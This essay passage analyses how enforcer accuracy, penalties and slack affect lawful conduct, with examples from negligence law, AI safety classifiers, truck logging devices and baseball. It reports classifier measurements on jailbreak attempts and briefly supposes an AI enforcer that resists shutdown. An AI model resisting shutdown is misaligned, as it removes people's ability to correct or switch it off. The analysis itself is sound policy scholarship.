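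They also found a penalty that removes the margin. Suppose the laboratory pays 2 for every unit by which its measured care falls short, so that a tiny shortfall costs almost nothing. At 10 units of care, half of all measurements come out too low. An extra unit therefore saves 2 half of the time, or 1 on average, which is what it costs. The laboratory takes 10 units of care whether σ is 8 or 0.01. This suggests that a designer who can't make an enforcer more accurate may still be able to make it deter less lawful conduct, by making its response proportionate.

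Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady argued that the law of negligence already works somewhat like this. Schwartz retells Kahan's example of a cricket ground whose owner must build a fence. If the fence is a foot too low, the owner should pay only for harm done by balls that a fence of the required height would have stopped. An owner who expects the court to demand too high a fence then has no reason to build it that high, because the extra foot costs more than the harm it prevents. Schwartz finds this persuasive in principle, but adds that when courts can't tell which harm the missing care would have prevented, as with a speeding driver, they often ignore the question.

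The same jump weakens the earlier sections' advice, from Becker, Polinsky and Shavell, to multiply a fine by one over the chance of detection. That advice suits a choice between two options, such as whether to commit murder. Calfee and Craswell found that the multiplier should be much smaller, and possibly less than one, when people choose how much care to take and more care makes a penalty less likely.

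A backstop enforcer could adopt part of this remedy by pausing a single step for a day while it checked, instead of closing the whole laboratory. But it couldn't start every response at zero, since even a small violation of a ban on pandemic viruses could kill millions of people.

### Stronger evidence and heavier sanctions

The law also controls errors by deciding how much evidence it requires before it imposes a sanction. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) modeled this choice with two groups of people, one that can commit a harmful act and one that can commit a benign act that looks similar. Each person knows what they would gain from acting, and acts if the gain exceeds the sanction they expect. The enforcer examines some of the acts and scores the evidence from each. Harmful acts tend to score higher, but the two ranges overlap. The enforcer imposes a sanction if the score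 exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold deters more harmful acts but also discourages, or "chills", more benign ones.

Kaplow found that it is generally better to raise the sanction and the threshold together. To see why, suppose that the enforcer examines every act, and that scores average 0 for benign acts and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Under each of the three policies in the table, a violator expects to lose 100.

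| Threshold | Chance of sanction, harmful act | Chance of sanction, benign act | Sanction | Expected loss from a benign act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 119 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 200 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 630 | 0.85 |

Cases that only just pass the threshold rest on the weakest evidence and include the largest share of innocent people. Dropping them spares many lawful people but weakens deterrence slightly. A heavier sanction restores deterrence to its original level, and the burden on lawful people falls by 95 percent.

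This result weakens the hope that fear of mistakes will make enforcers lenient. Kaplow remarks that the possibility of mistakes makes moderate penalties harder to justify, even for acts that do little harm. But accuracy can achieve the same thing without severe penalties. If the enforcer's evidence improves until harmful acts have scores centred on 6, a threshold of 3 catches 99.9 percent of them. The sanction can then be about 100, and a lawful person's expected loss is only 0.14.

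Kaplow also identifies cases where raising both together may not be worthwhile. If the enforcer pays for each audit, people who return to lawful activities add to the cost of auditing. If the sanction is prison, which costs society money and causes misery, more people in the activity can mean more people in prison. His result can also fail when investigations start only after a harmful act has come to light.

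With a threshold of 3 in the table, an enforcer lets five out of six harmful acts go unpunished and relies on the size of the sanction to deter people from attempting them. That may be acceptable for illegal dumping, but it isn't for a virus release. An enforcer that has to prevent disasters by stopping them in advance can't make up for weaker detection with heavier punishment, so better evidence is its main way to avoid interfering with lawful people.

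In this model, wrongful sanctions can become more common as the enforcer becomes more accurate, because more lawful people act. Suppose again that 1,000 people have lawful projects with gains spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a wrongful sanction means a loss of 1,000. If lawful people face an 8 percent chance of a sanction, they expect to lose 80, so only 200 of them go ahead, and the enforcer wrongly sanctions 16. If the chance falls to 5 percent, 500 go ahead and it wrongly sanctions 25. A low count of wrongful sanctions may therefore just mean that most people are too frightened to do anything that might lead to one.

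### Who benefits from better evidence

An enforcer with better evidence can accuse fewer lawful people without missing more violators, or catch more violators without accusing more lawful people. Suppose the designers of a backstop enforcer require it to miss no more than one violation in a thousand. If benign scores are centred on 0 and harmful scores on 2, it must stop 86 percent of lawful acts. That share falls to 18 percent if the harmful scores are centred on 4, and to 0.18 percent if they are centred on 6.

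In this example lawful people receive all the benefit of better evidence because the designers hold the miss rate fixed. But designers who fear a pandemic might use better evidence to demand that the enforcer miss no more than one violation in a million. With harmful scores centred on 6, it would then stop about 11 percent of lawful acts, about 60 times as many as under the older requirement but still fewer than it stopped with the weaker evidence.

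*Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* (Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana, 2020) shows that even ordinary voters might use better evidence in this way. In its model, citizens choose how often the legal system may convict innocent people, knowing that a higher rate also catches more offenders. In one numerical example with a fairly small harm, better evidence raises the typical voter's preferred rate of wrongful conviction from 1.3 percent to 3.8 percent, and an offender's chance of conviction rises from about 6 percent to 27 percent. Voters prefer a stricter system because convictions, which deterred too few crimes to be worth much when evidence was poor, now deter more. The extra convictions can even leave society worse off, because law-abiding voters ignore part of the burden that punishment places on other people.

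Their result reverses for serious crimes. If the harm is large enough, and if better evidence brings diminishing returns from convicting more readily, voters prefer fewer wrongful convictions as evidence improves. This is mildly reassuring about bans on invasions and engineered viruses, but less so about the night watchman's rule against underhanded negotiating tactics, which would cover many minor acts.

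An enforcer may also keep a safety margin. Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, found that firms benefit from uncertainty when they need prior approval from a cautious regulator. Suppose the rule requires 10 units of care but the regulator approves only projects that measure at least 12, to avoid later regret. A lawful project with 10.5 units of care has a 23 percent chance of approval if σ = 2, but practically none if σ = 0.1. Greater accuracy helps lawful people only if the enforcer also moves its cut-off to the level the rule requires.

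### Believed error rates

People act on their beliefs about the law, as Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci emphasise, so a laboratory that believes σ = 2 will keep a margin of 3.33 even if σ is actually 0.01. It gains nothing from the improvement until it revises that belief.

It may take a long time to learn how often the enforcer condemns lawful conduct. To be 95 percent confident that it condemns fewer than one lawful experiment in 10,000, an observer would have to see it judge about 30,000 lawful experiments in a row without condemning any. The laboratories in the earlier example run 10,000 experiments a year between them, so this would take about three years. No single laboratory could learn the error rate from its own record. Somebody other than the enforcer would also have to decide which condemnations were mistakes, which is difficult if the enforcer must keep its methods secret from people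 trying to evade it.

Caution also prevents people from learning how accurate the enforcer is. The head who drops the vaccine study never finds out whether the enforcer would have allowed it. A laboratory that stays 3.33 units from the line will almost never lose anything to an accurate enforcer, but it would rarely have lost anything to a mediocre one either, so its experience gives it little reason to move closer.

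An enforcer could help by publishing its error rates, letting independent examiners test it with harmless decoys, and answering questions before people commit money to a project. If a laboratory could ask whether an experiment is allowed and rely on the answer, it would hardly need to know the general error rate. Asking in advance only works if people trust the enforcer not to treat the question as suspicious.

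### False positives in current AI safeguards

Some AI developers already use classifiers, which act something like small enforcers. These separate AI systems screen questions and answers and block those that might help somebody build a weapon or attack a computer network. Like a backstop enforcer, a classifier mainly stops conduct rather than punishing it, and it sometimes blocks lawful users by mistake.

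In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how often their classifiers missed attempts to evade a model's restrictions and how often they blocked harmless requests. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a general way around an early prototype and failed, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The developers then built a more precise version. Of 10,000 artificially generated prompts designed to evade the model's restrictions, 86 percent succeeded without the new classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer system refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

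Those are the company's own measurements, and averages over all traffic don't show who bears the mistakes. If one conversation in 200 concerned laboratory biology and all the wrongful refusals fell on those conversations, a rate of 0.05 percent overall would mean refusing one biology conversation in ten. Kaplow's model suggests that this concentration usually makes the damage worse, because a large risk for a few people discourages some who had much to gain, while a small risk spread over many people discourages only those who had little to gain.

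Anthropic's figures are an even poorer guide for security researchers, because these classifiers mainly target chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Reading requests more accurately may also not be enough for cyber safeguards, because a program's owner and somebody planning to attack it may ask a model to find its flaws in exactly the same words. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in February 2026 when it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber. Under this programme, security professionals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their teams, to do defensive work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI still forbids these users to steal data, make malware or run destructive tests without permission.

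Vetting improves accuracy by adding information about the person to information about the request. In the earlier example with harmful scores centred on 4, the enforcer had to stop 18 percent of lawful acts to miss only one violation in a thousand. If vetted users were 100 times less likely to attempt a violation, the enforcer could miss one in ten of their violations and still let through no more violations per request than it does for everyone else. It would then need to stop only about 0.3 percent of their lawful acts.

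Only applicants who pass the vetting benefit. An established laboratory can supply references and documents, so it would probably get an exemption. A student with no employer to vouch for them, or a hobbyist who prefers not to hand over a passport, would still face the 18 percent.

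## Freedom that depends on imperfect enforcement

A more accurate enforcer gives lawful people less to fear, but it also catches people whose violations do no harm, and a few whose violations do some good. Critics of perfect enforcement worry about these people. In the sum R = P − M + S, they are defending S, the slack. Their argument has four premises:

- Laws forbid some conduct that they ought to allow.
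- People do some of it anyway, because enforcers don't notice or don't act.
- A much better enforcer would stop them.
- Lawmakers wouldn't correct the laws soon enough to make up for the loss.

If all four are true, better enforcement would take worthwhile conduct away from people, at least for a while. The claim that laws forbid too much is hard to deny. *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, by the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike (2013), quotes a law professor's report that the research service of the US Congress can't count the federal crimes. One of them is possessing a lobster below a certain size, even if it was a gift or died of natural causes. An enforcer that detected nearly everything and judged it well would clearly catch the lobster's owner. The dispute is therefore mostly about who benefits from imperfect enforcement now, and what lawmakers would do if enforcement became nearly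 perfect.

Defenders of slack in enforcement value it for more than softening bad rules. They claim that it lets people find out that a law is wrong, leaves room for conscience, and keeps obedience a moral choice. An enforcer could threaten one of these benefits without threatening the others.

### Rules that reach too far

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, studied "impossibility structures", government measures that make a kind of crime practically impossible. His main example is a form of interdiction built into the car, a device that stops the car from moving if the driver is drunk. The US government and carmakers were developing the device at the time.

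Rich asks how such devices would affect rules that forbid harmless acts along with harmful ones. A city might set a speed limit because most accidents on a certain road involve cars that exceed it. Some people could drive faster safely, and under ordinary policing they sometimes do, but a device that held every car to the limit would stop them.

Whether that is a loss depends on who gets away with speeding. Suppose 100 drivers a day would like to exceed the limit, 80 of them safely and 20 dangerously. Each safe fast trip is worth 5, and each dangerous one does 30 in harm on average. Perfect enforcement yields 0, because nobody speeds. If the police are patchy and half of each group gets through, the gain is 200 and the harm is 300, so the city is 100 worse off than under perfect enforcement. If officers instead pull over the people who weave between lanes, and let 60 safe drivers and 5 dangerous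 ones go, the city is 150 better off. Imperfect enforcement makes up for a rule's breadth only when it mainly lets harmless violations through. With these numbers, at least six safe drivers have to get through for every dangerous one for the city to break even.

Emergencies are the clearest case of a harmless violation. Rich mentions a driver rushing an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters a closed port in a storm. Prosecutors usually drop such cases, or a court accepts that the act was necessary. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) adds a driver whose wife has gone into labour. A speed camera will still issue the fine, but a judge can cancel it. If a device limits the car's speed, the couple will arrive late, and no later ruling can correct that. The device could include an emergency override, though Rich expects people would abuse it.

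The usual reply is that officials give slack according to whom they like, whom they fear and where they patrol, rather than how harmless the conduct is. Marlinspike uses marijuana as an example of a bad law, but it is also an example of uneven enforcement. In 2013 the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Black Americans were almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing it, although the two groups used it at similar rates. Rich counts the removal of this discretion among the main benefits of impossibility structures. If nobody can commit the offence, officers can't choose whom to stop for it, and they also stop fewer innocent people.

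Marlinspike fears that better detection would make selective punishment worse. If officials record everything, and everyone eventually breaks some obscure law, officials can punish whomever they like. Suppose officials learn of one violation in 20 by chance and punish every one they find. Everyone who breaks the rule then runs a 5 percent risk of punishment. If officials instead learn of every violation and choose 5 percent to punish, the average risk is the same, but they can raise any particular person's risk to 100 percent.

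That is a serious objection to pairing near-perfect detection with wide discretion. It doesn't apply to an enforcer that treats every violation alike, the kind Marlinspike attacks elsewhere in the same essay. A single enforcer can't have both faults at once, although a government moving from patchy policing to perfect enforcement might well pass through a stage of near-perfect detection and wide discretion.

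Custers proposes that officers keep their discretion but explain how they use it. They would enforce a rule by default and could depart from it if they gave a reason. Software would record these departures so that others could check them for consistency, which would make favouritism easier to see. The proposal would also allow some leniency on purpose, which is better than relying on the police being too busy to enforce a rule.

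### Finding out that a law is wrong

Marlinspike's best-known argument is that imperfect enforcement allows laws to improve. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy law had made homosexual relationships criminal until 2001. Colorado and Washington had recently legalised marijuana, which many residents had smoked illegally for decades. If these states had enforced their laws perfectly since the 1850s, he argues, hardly anyone would have known a same-sex couple or tried marijuana, and voters would have had no reason to change the law.

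He thinks free speech isn't enough on its own. People mostly want things they have some experience of, so hearing about a different way of living persuades them less than seeing somebody live that way.

Custers makes a similar point with an analogy from biology. A species adapts because its members vary and the environment favours some variations over others. In a legal system, violations supply the variation, and legislators and courts do the selecting. Custers grants that most violations are bad, just as most mutations are bad for the animal, but they are still useful if they show lawmakers options they would otherwise have missed.

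But people can also learn from places with different laws. Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriage from 2004, so Minnesotans could see how it went without breaking the law. Medical trials can test a banned drug under licence. These alternatives weaken the claim that lawbreaking was necessary, but they don't refute it, because someone had to try the change before others could learn from it. Even the Dutch cannabis cafés that foreign reformers have long cited depend on a policy of not prosecuting sales that are still illegal.

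A worldwide prohibition would close off most of these substitutes. When a state bans something by mistake, people can see what happens across the border. They could not make that comparison if a backstop enforcer imposed the ban everywhere. Marlinspike wrote about American police, but his argument is stronger against a global enforcer.

A violation can teach people something only if somebody sees it or hears about it. Same-sex couples who hid for their whole lives changed fewer minds than couples who came out to their families. So the conduct has to go unpunished, or be punished mildly enough that people will admit to it, which matters more than whether the police could have detected it. Society also has to be able to recover if the conduct proves harmful. If marijuana had been far more dangerous than its users believed, the states could have kept banning it and treated the people it had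 hurt.

### Conscience and disobedience

Civil disobedience is the deliberate, usually public breaking of a law considered unjust, in the hope of changing it. Custers points to South Africa under apartheid and to segregation in the United States, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules. People without a vote, or without a vote that counted, often had to break the law before anyone would negotiate with them.

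The German legal scholar Timo Rademacher has looked for a "right to violate the law" to defend this room to act. He argues that the older constitutional objections to automated enforcement, that surveillance sweeps up innocent people and frightens others out of lawful conduct, are weakening as machines make fewer mistakes. Any objection to an enforcer that makes no errors has to concern its effect on people who do break the law.

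Disobedience does not always depend on imperfect enforcement. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote that someone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty, and the arrests helped move the public. Perfect detection and perfectly reliable fines would not have stopped him, but making the violations impossible would have. If lunch counters in the segregated South had been able to lock out every Black customer, there would have been no sit-ins for the public to see.

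Other acts of conscience depend on secrecy. After the US Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, people could hide escaped slaves only because slave catchers didn't know which houses to search. An accurate enforcer of that law would have returned the fugitives to slavery, even if it punished their hosts lightly.

The standard answer is that nobody has a right to do wrong. Rich agrees that American law recognises no right to commit crimes. Custers calls such a right an oxymoron, because rules would be pointless if everyone could choose which to follow, and says that if anyone needs a right here, it is the officer, who needs one not to enforce. The lawyer Steven Foster gives the most careful version in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, arguing that if the legal code were just, a government could enforce it perfectly, since no one may claim a right to commit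 a wrong.

The answer depends mostly on Foster's condition. The people who hid fugitives did wrong only in the sense that they broke the law, so the answer holds for just rules but fails for unjust ones, which are the ones in dispute. Even for just rules, the answer is weaker than it seems. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that people have a right to do some morally wrong things, such as supporting a racist political party, because having a right means that others may not interfere with the choice.

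A better answer to the argument from conscience is that a person's sincerity doesn't show whether their actions are harmful. The members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo who released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 believed in what they were doing. An enforcer that made exceptions for conscience would have to judge whose conscience was right, and the exceptions would then cover only people who agreed with the enforcer.

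### Being unable to do wrong

The remaining claim is about how enforcement affects character. Ordinary law forbids an act, while an impossibility structure, Rich observes, makes the act impossible. The British legal theorist Roger Brownsword similarly distinguishes rules that appeal to what is right, rules that appeal to self-interest, and technical measures that leave people to consider only what is possible. He worries that a community that relies more and more on such measures will lose the habit of asking what it ought to do. Foster, who sets out the case for perfect enforcement but sides with virtue, thinks that people who obey because somebody is always watching never develop the judgement that self-government needs.

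Rich adds that when a court convicts and punishes someone, everyone else learns that the act was wrong as well as illegal. The better a device prevents a crime, the fewer convictions there are to learn from.

He also describes an opposite effect, in which people come to see something as socially unacceptable because hardly anybody does it, and press the few who still try it to stop. That pressure comes from a wish to conform, as he points out, so it is a poor substitute for moral understanding. But people learn much of ordinary decency this way, with or without devices.

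A stronger reply comes from a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man called Black wants Jones to do something, and will force him to do it only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do it, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt argued that Jones is fully responsible, even though he couldn't have done anything else, because Black played no part in what happened.

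A backstop enforcer that waits for an attempt is in Black's position. A researcher who considers making a banned virus, and drops the idea because it would be monstrous, has made a moral choice even if the enforcer would have stopped the work in week 11. The reply is weaker if people know that the act is impossible and so never consider it, because then they have made no decision to take credit for. It fails if the enforcer acts on predictions of what people will decide. Rich raises this kind of objection in a newspaper article, *The Perfect Non-Crime* (2012), where his main complaint is that perfect prevention threatens freedom of thought, including the freedom to think about committing a crime and then not commit it.

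Rich also noticed an advantage of accurate interdiction. If a device stops only real violations, people with no wish to break the law need no safety margin, because the device will stop them if they misjudge. For this to work, the enforcer must not treat a blocked attempt as evidence of guilt, and being stopped must cause people little trouble. Rich accepts the first condition, since a careful person and a would-be criminal now look the same from the outside.

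### Whether strict enforcement gets bad laws repealed

All four claims are much weaker if lawmakers repair bad laws quickly, and some people think strict enforcement would make them do so. Ulysses Grant said in his first inaugural address, in 1869, that he knew no way of getting "bad or obnoxious laws" repealed that was "so effective as their stringent execution." Foster gives a modern version of this argument before rejecting it. American drivers routinely travel three to seven miles an hour over the limit. If cameras fined every car going one mile an hour over, drivers would complain until their representatives raised the limit.

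The legal scholar William Stuntz's *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) gives a reason to think that imperfect enforcement keeps bad laws in place. Legislators win votes by looking tough on crime and lose few by writing laws too broadly, because prosecutors seldom use the extra reach of those laws against ordinary voters. Prosecutors like broad laws because they make guilty pleas easier to get. Both groups therefore gain from a criminal code that forbids far more than anyone wants to punish. On this account, the people who would otherwise demand repeal don't, because the laws are seldom enforced against them.

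The history of blasphemy laws fits both sides. Custers cites them as rules that died out gradually, because many Western countries stopped enforcing them in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. One of his examples is Denmark, where the law went unused for more than 40 years but nobody managed to repeal it. Then in 2017 prosecutors charged a man under it for burning a Quran, and parliament repealed it within months. That looks more like Grant's mechanism than natural selection, though it is only one case.

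Strict enforcement can also provoke a backlash. In the 1970s US regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that kept them from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt. Rich recounts that Congress prohibited the regulators from requiring it after complaints about "Big Brotherism." When the Iowa Senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, supporters of the ban argued that drivers deserved a sporting chance of not being caught. In both cases the public wanted its leeway back rather than a better rule about seat belts or speed, and removing the machine was the easiest way to get it.

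### Truck drivers and the electronic logbook

American limits on truck drivers' hours offer a fairly direct test of what happens when an enforcer makes an imperfect rule harder to evade. Federal law has limited how long truckers may work since the late 1930s. According to FreightWaves, a trade publication, they may now drive at most 11 hours a day within a 14-hour window. The limits are meant to keep exhausted people off the road, with hours serving as a rough measure of exhaustion. The historian Marc Levinson, in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, notes that truckers, employers and customers have been evading the limits for as long as they have existed. Paper logbooks made this easy.

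From December 2017 the government required nearly all trucks to carry an electronic logging device that connects to the engine and is much harder to falsify than a paper log. The limits on drivers' hours stayed the same. Officials had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, compared small trucking firms with large ones that had installed the devices years before. The rule changed little for the large firms, so most changes among them would have happened anyway, for instance because of more traffic. The researchers subtracted these changes from the changes among the small firms. Their data covered about four million roadside inspections and all the crashes that firms had to report between January 2017 and September 2018.

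Firms with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the hours rules after monitoring devices became mandatory, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. But they had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Their crashes did not fall compared with those of large firms, and may have risen.

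This is probably because most of these drivers are paid by the mile. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour has to average about 65 to go as far in the legal 11 hours. Research has linked fatal crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so reducing fatigue at the expense of faster driving may have done more harm than good.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier article by the same researchers in the trade magazine MH&L News, gives figures that show who had been using the slack. Before the devices, inspectors found an intentional violation in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent drivers. This fell to 6 percent once the government enforced the requirement strictly, then levelled off, probably because inspections are rare. The rate for large firms hardly changed. Large firms could also live with the hours rules more easily,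 because they can leave spare trailers at a customer's warehouse and drive off with a loaded one, while an independent driver loses hours waiting for the loading. The slack here had partly compensated small operators for a rule that suited large ones, rather than going mainly to the powerful.

Not everyone accepts the findings on speeding. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reported an industry-wide analysis in which speeding violations fell sharply in the eight months after strict enforcement began in April 2018. The analyst attributed the fall to speed-monitoring systems often sold with the logging devices. Both results could be right, since industry-wide figures include large fleets that the mandate barely affected. If the analyst's explanation is correct, it supports the researchers' account, because drivers had less reason to make up time by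 speeding once someone was monitoring their speed too. The evidence on safety mostly agrees. Elking (2022) used a similar method and found that the mandate did not reduce road deaths.

The study is good evidence that enforcing one rule more strictly can lead people to break another, and that full compliance with a rule doesn't necessarily make anyone safer if the rule is a poor proxy for safety. But it covers only the first nine months and counts only the violations that inspectors recorded.

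Later events partly support Grant. Truckers had put up with the hours rules for years while they could fudge their logbooks, and the devices gave them a reason to complain loudly. The regulator soon began to reconsider the rules, and in 2020 it loosened them. Drivers could now take their compulsory half-hour break while doing work other than driving, for example, but the 11-hour limit stayed.

### A lawmaker for a global enforcer

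The truckers' complaints worked because a federal agency heard them and could change the rule. Grant's remedy works only if people feel the burden of a bad rule and can reach a lawmaker with the power to amend it. It is doubtful whether people subject to a backstop enforcer with a fixed mandate would have such a lawmaker.

The night watchman proposal allows amendments by consensus of the major powers, which makes the enforcer's mistakes hard to correct. Suppose there are five such powers, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting a sensible correction. All five will agree only 17 percent of the time, while a simple majority would pass it 84 percent of the time. The high threshold also protects the enforcer from capture by blocking bad amendments. If each power has a 20 percent chance of supporting a bad amendment, a majority would pass it about 6 percent of the time, and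 a consensus almost never would.

The people a rule burdens may also have no influence on the five. A ban on pandemic viruses would trouble a few thousand laboratories, some of them in countries that never signed the treaty, whereas the seat belt interlock annoyed nearly everyone who bought a new car, all of whom had a representative in Congress. A lenient enforcer would make this problem worse, because people complain less about a rule that never sends anyone to prison. The laboratory head who gave up the vaccine study has no action by the enforcer to complain about.

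Custers cites estimates that the average written constitution lasts about 17 years, and that Dutch laws undergo some change every five years on average. A list of prohibitions that stayed the same for a century would last about six times as long as the average constitution. One remedy is to let each prohibition expire after, say, 20 years unless the powers renew it. That would suit a ban on underhanded negotiating tactics, which is probably wrong in places and could lapse without disaster. It would be dangerous for a ban on pandemic viruses, because even if each of the five powers were 95 percent likely to vote for renewal, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one refused and the ban lapsed.

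An enforcer that resists shutdown would also remove the option that American voters used with the seat belt device. People couldn't switch the enforcer off, so they would have to get the rule amended. That might be healthy under a government with a working legislature, but it could leave people with no remedy where amendment needs five powers to agree.

### When the rules concern only catastrophes

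Critics of perfect enforcement mostly write about speeding, drugs and copyright. In a newspaper article, Rich objects to prevention for "most offenses", which leaves room for exceptions, and he notes elsewhere that much of society would accept nearly any sacrifice to stop the most serious crimes. Custers, drawing on Rademacher, thinks societies should choose which rules need unconditional compliance. A ban on making viruses that could kill millions would be among the first such rules.

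Slack in enforcing such a ban does more harm than good on balance, even if most violations are harmless. Suppose that ten teams break the ban each year. Nine of them learn something worth $10 million each, and the tenth risks starting a pandemic that would kill a million people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The nine successes are worth $90 million together, so they outweigh the expected loss only if the tenth team's risk is below about one in 110,000.

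Trial and error is even less useful here. The postdoctoral researcher who took an approved experiment one step too far told nobody, so nobody learned from it whether the ban was too strict. If something had escaped, the lesson would have come too late. If the ban does forbid some safe experiments, a licensed trial in a secure laboratory can show this better than a secret breach.

There is still a case for softening broad rules, because even a rule about catastrophes can be too broad. A ban on making pandemic viruses forbids an act that is dangerous only if the virus gets out. Suppose an outbreak has already begun and the head of a laboratory needs to grow the live virus to test a vaccine. A strict enforcer would stop the work, and thousands of people might die because of the delay. The sensible remedy is a fast procedure for granting permission, since an enforcer that overlooked such work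 would also overlook an attacker who claimed to be making a vaccine. Unlike Custers's human officers, though, a permission procedure helps only with emergencies that somebody foresaw or that somebody with authority will look at in time.

Hardly anyone ever has to decide whether to start a pandemic. A person who can't start one can still lie, betray a friend or refuse to help a stranger, so a short list of prohibitions leaves nearly all the choices that Brownsword and Foster worry people will lose. A longer list is less reassuring because it can remove choices that people do face and that test their character, such as a diplomat's decision about whether to make an underhanded threat.

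The argument from conscience is harder to dismiss because of the ban on invasions. At the end of 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia and within weeks drove out the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. Vietnam had its own reasons, and most governments condemned the invasion, but it ended the killing. An enforcer that stopped every invasion would have stopped that one. The night watchman is also supposed to prevent genocide, so it should have acted against the Khmer Rouge itself, and no invasion would have been needed to end the killing. But it might have failed to act, for example if it interpreted "genocide" narrowly, since many of the victims were killed for their class or politics. Its ban on invasions would then have prevented anyone else from stepping in.

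## Cases that the rule itself does not settle

Lawyers still disagree about whether the Khmer Rouge's killing of fellow Khmers was genocide, because the 1948 Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups but not political ones. Even an enforcer that saw every killing and knew every killer's motive might not have known whether its ban on genocide covered these killings.

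An enforcer can accurately tell violations from lawful acts only if every act is already one or the other. When the rule doesn't settle a case, there is no correct verdict, but the enforcer still has to either intervene or not. People who can't predict which it will do have a reason to avoid such acts, even if they completely trust its grasp of the facts.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave this problem its usual name, the open texture of rules, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and inspecting the toy more closely wouldn't help.

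He gave two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they never considered how much quiet they would give up for the children's enjoyment. Somebody has to make that choice when the first toy car turns up. A superintelligence might foresee far more cases than any legislature, but it can't discover a choice that nobody has made.

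Suppose the head of the virus laboratory finally runs the vaccine study. The team grows the weakened strain in a new type of cell, and after several rounds a variant appears that spreads between people. The ban covers such a variant only if it causes serious disease. The enforcer correctly forecasts that the variant would infect a billion people if it escaped and put one in 2,000 of them in hospital. Almost everyone infected would have only a mild cold, but 500,000 people would end up in hospital. Whether the disease is "serious" depends on whether the founders were thinking of the typical patient or of the hospitals, and they may not have thought about either. It is just as unclear whether producing the variant by accident counts as "making" it.

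US officials have faced a similar question under a 2017 health department policy that required extra review for research likely to make dangerous viruses more transmissible or more harmful, but exempted work on developing and producing vaccines. The exemption would help our laboratory only if a study of which variants a vaccine should cover counts as developing a vaccine.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, denied that hard cases lack answers. In a 1975 article he imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman skill and patience who finds the principles that best justify the whole body of law and applies them to each case. A superintelligent enforcer would come about as close to Hercules as anything could, so if Dworkin was right, it would meet very few truly unsettled cases. But Hercules works from a long record of statutes and judgments. A treaty with seven duties would give him little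 to interpret, and the powers that signed it may have chosen vague words because they disagreed about the principles. Even if a right answer exists, the head of the laboratory can't work it out, so the threat of enforcement hangs over the study until somebody announces the answer.

### Seven years to automate the strike zone

Even a rule that seems to have no open texture can take years to automate. In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire must decide whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. If it did, the pitch counts against the batter, and otherwise it counts against the pitcher. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Major League Baseball took seven years, from 2019, to work out how to use a camera system for these decisions, although its rulebook defines the box. The zone the league now enforces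 differs from the one in the rulebook.

| | Rulebook zone | Automated zone |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, when ready to swing | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, when ready to swing | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | Three-dimensional box over the plate | Flat plane at the middle of the plate |

The league gave up on the batter's stance partly because its cameras had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder. It then chose the percentages by watching how each setting affected the game. It hoped a smaller zone would reduce strikeouts and so give fans more action, but walks rose as strikeouts fell. It settled on a zone slightly smaller than the one umpires had been calling.

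The flat plane was a response to curveballs, which drop so steeply that they can clip the box. Under the rulebook such a pitch is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. When the league tried a three-dimensional zone in 2019, players complained. An executive recalled umpires warning that if they called some of these pitches strikes, "the dugouts are going to go crazy and nobody's going to believe it."

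League officials put the ball-tracking system's median error at 0.17 inches. In the trials, the top of the strike zone ranged from 51 to 56 percent of the batter's height, a difference of 3.6 inches for a batter six feet tall, or about 21 times the median error. Whether a high pitch was a strike therefore depended far more on the league's choice of zone than on how accurately the system tracked the ball.

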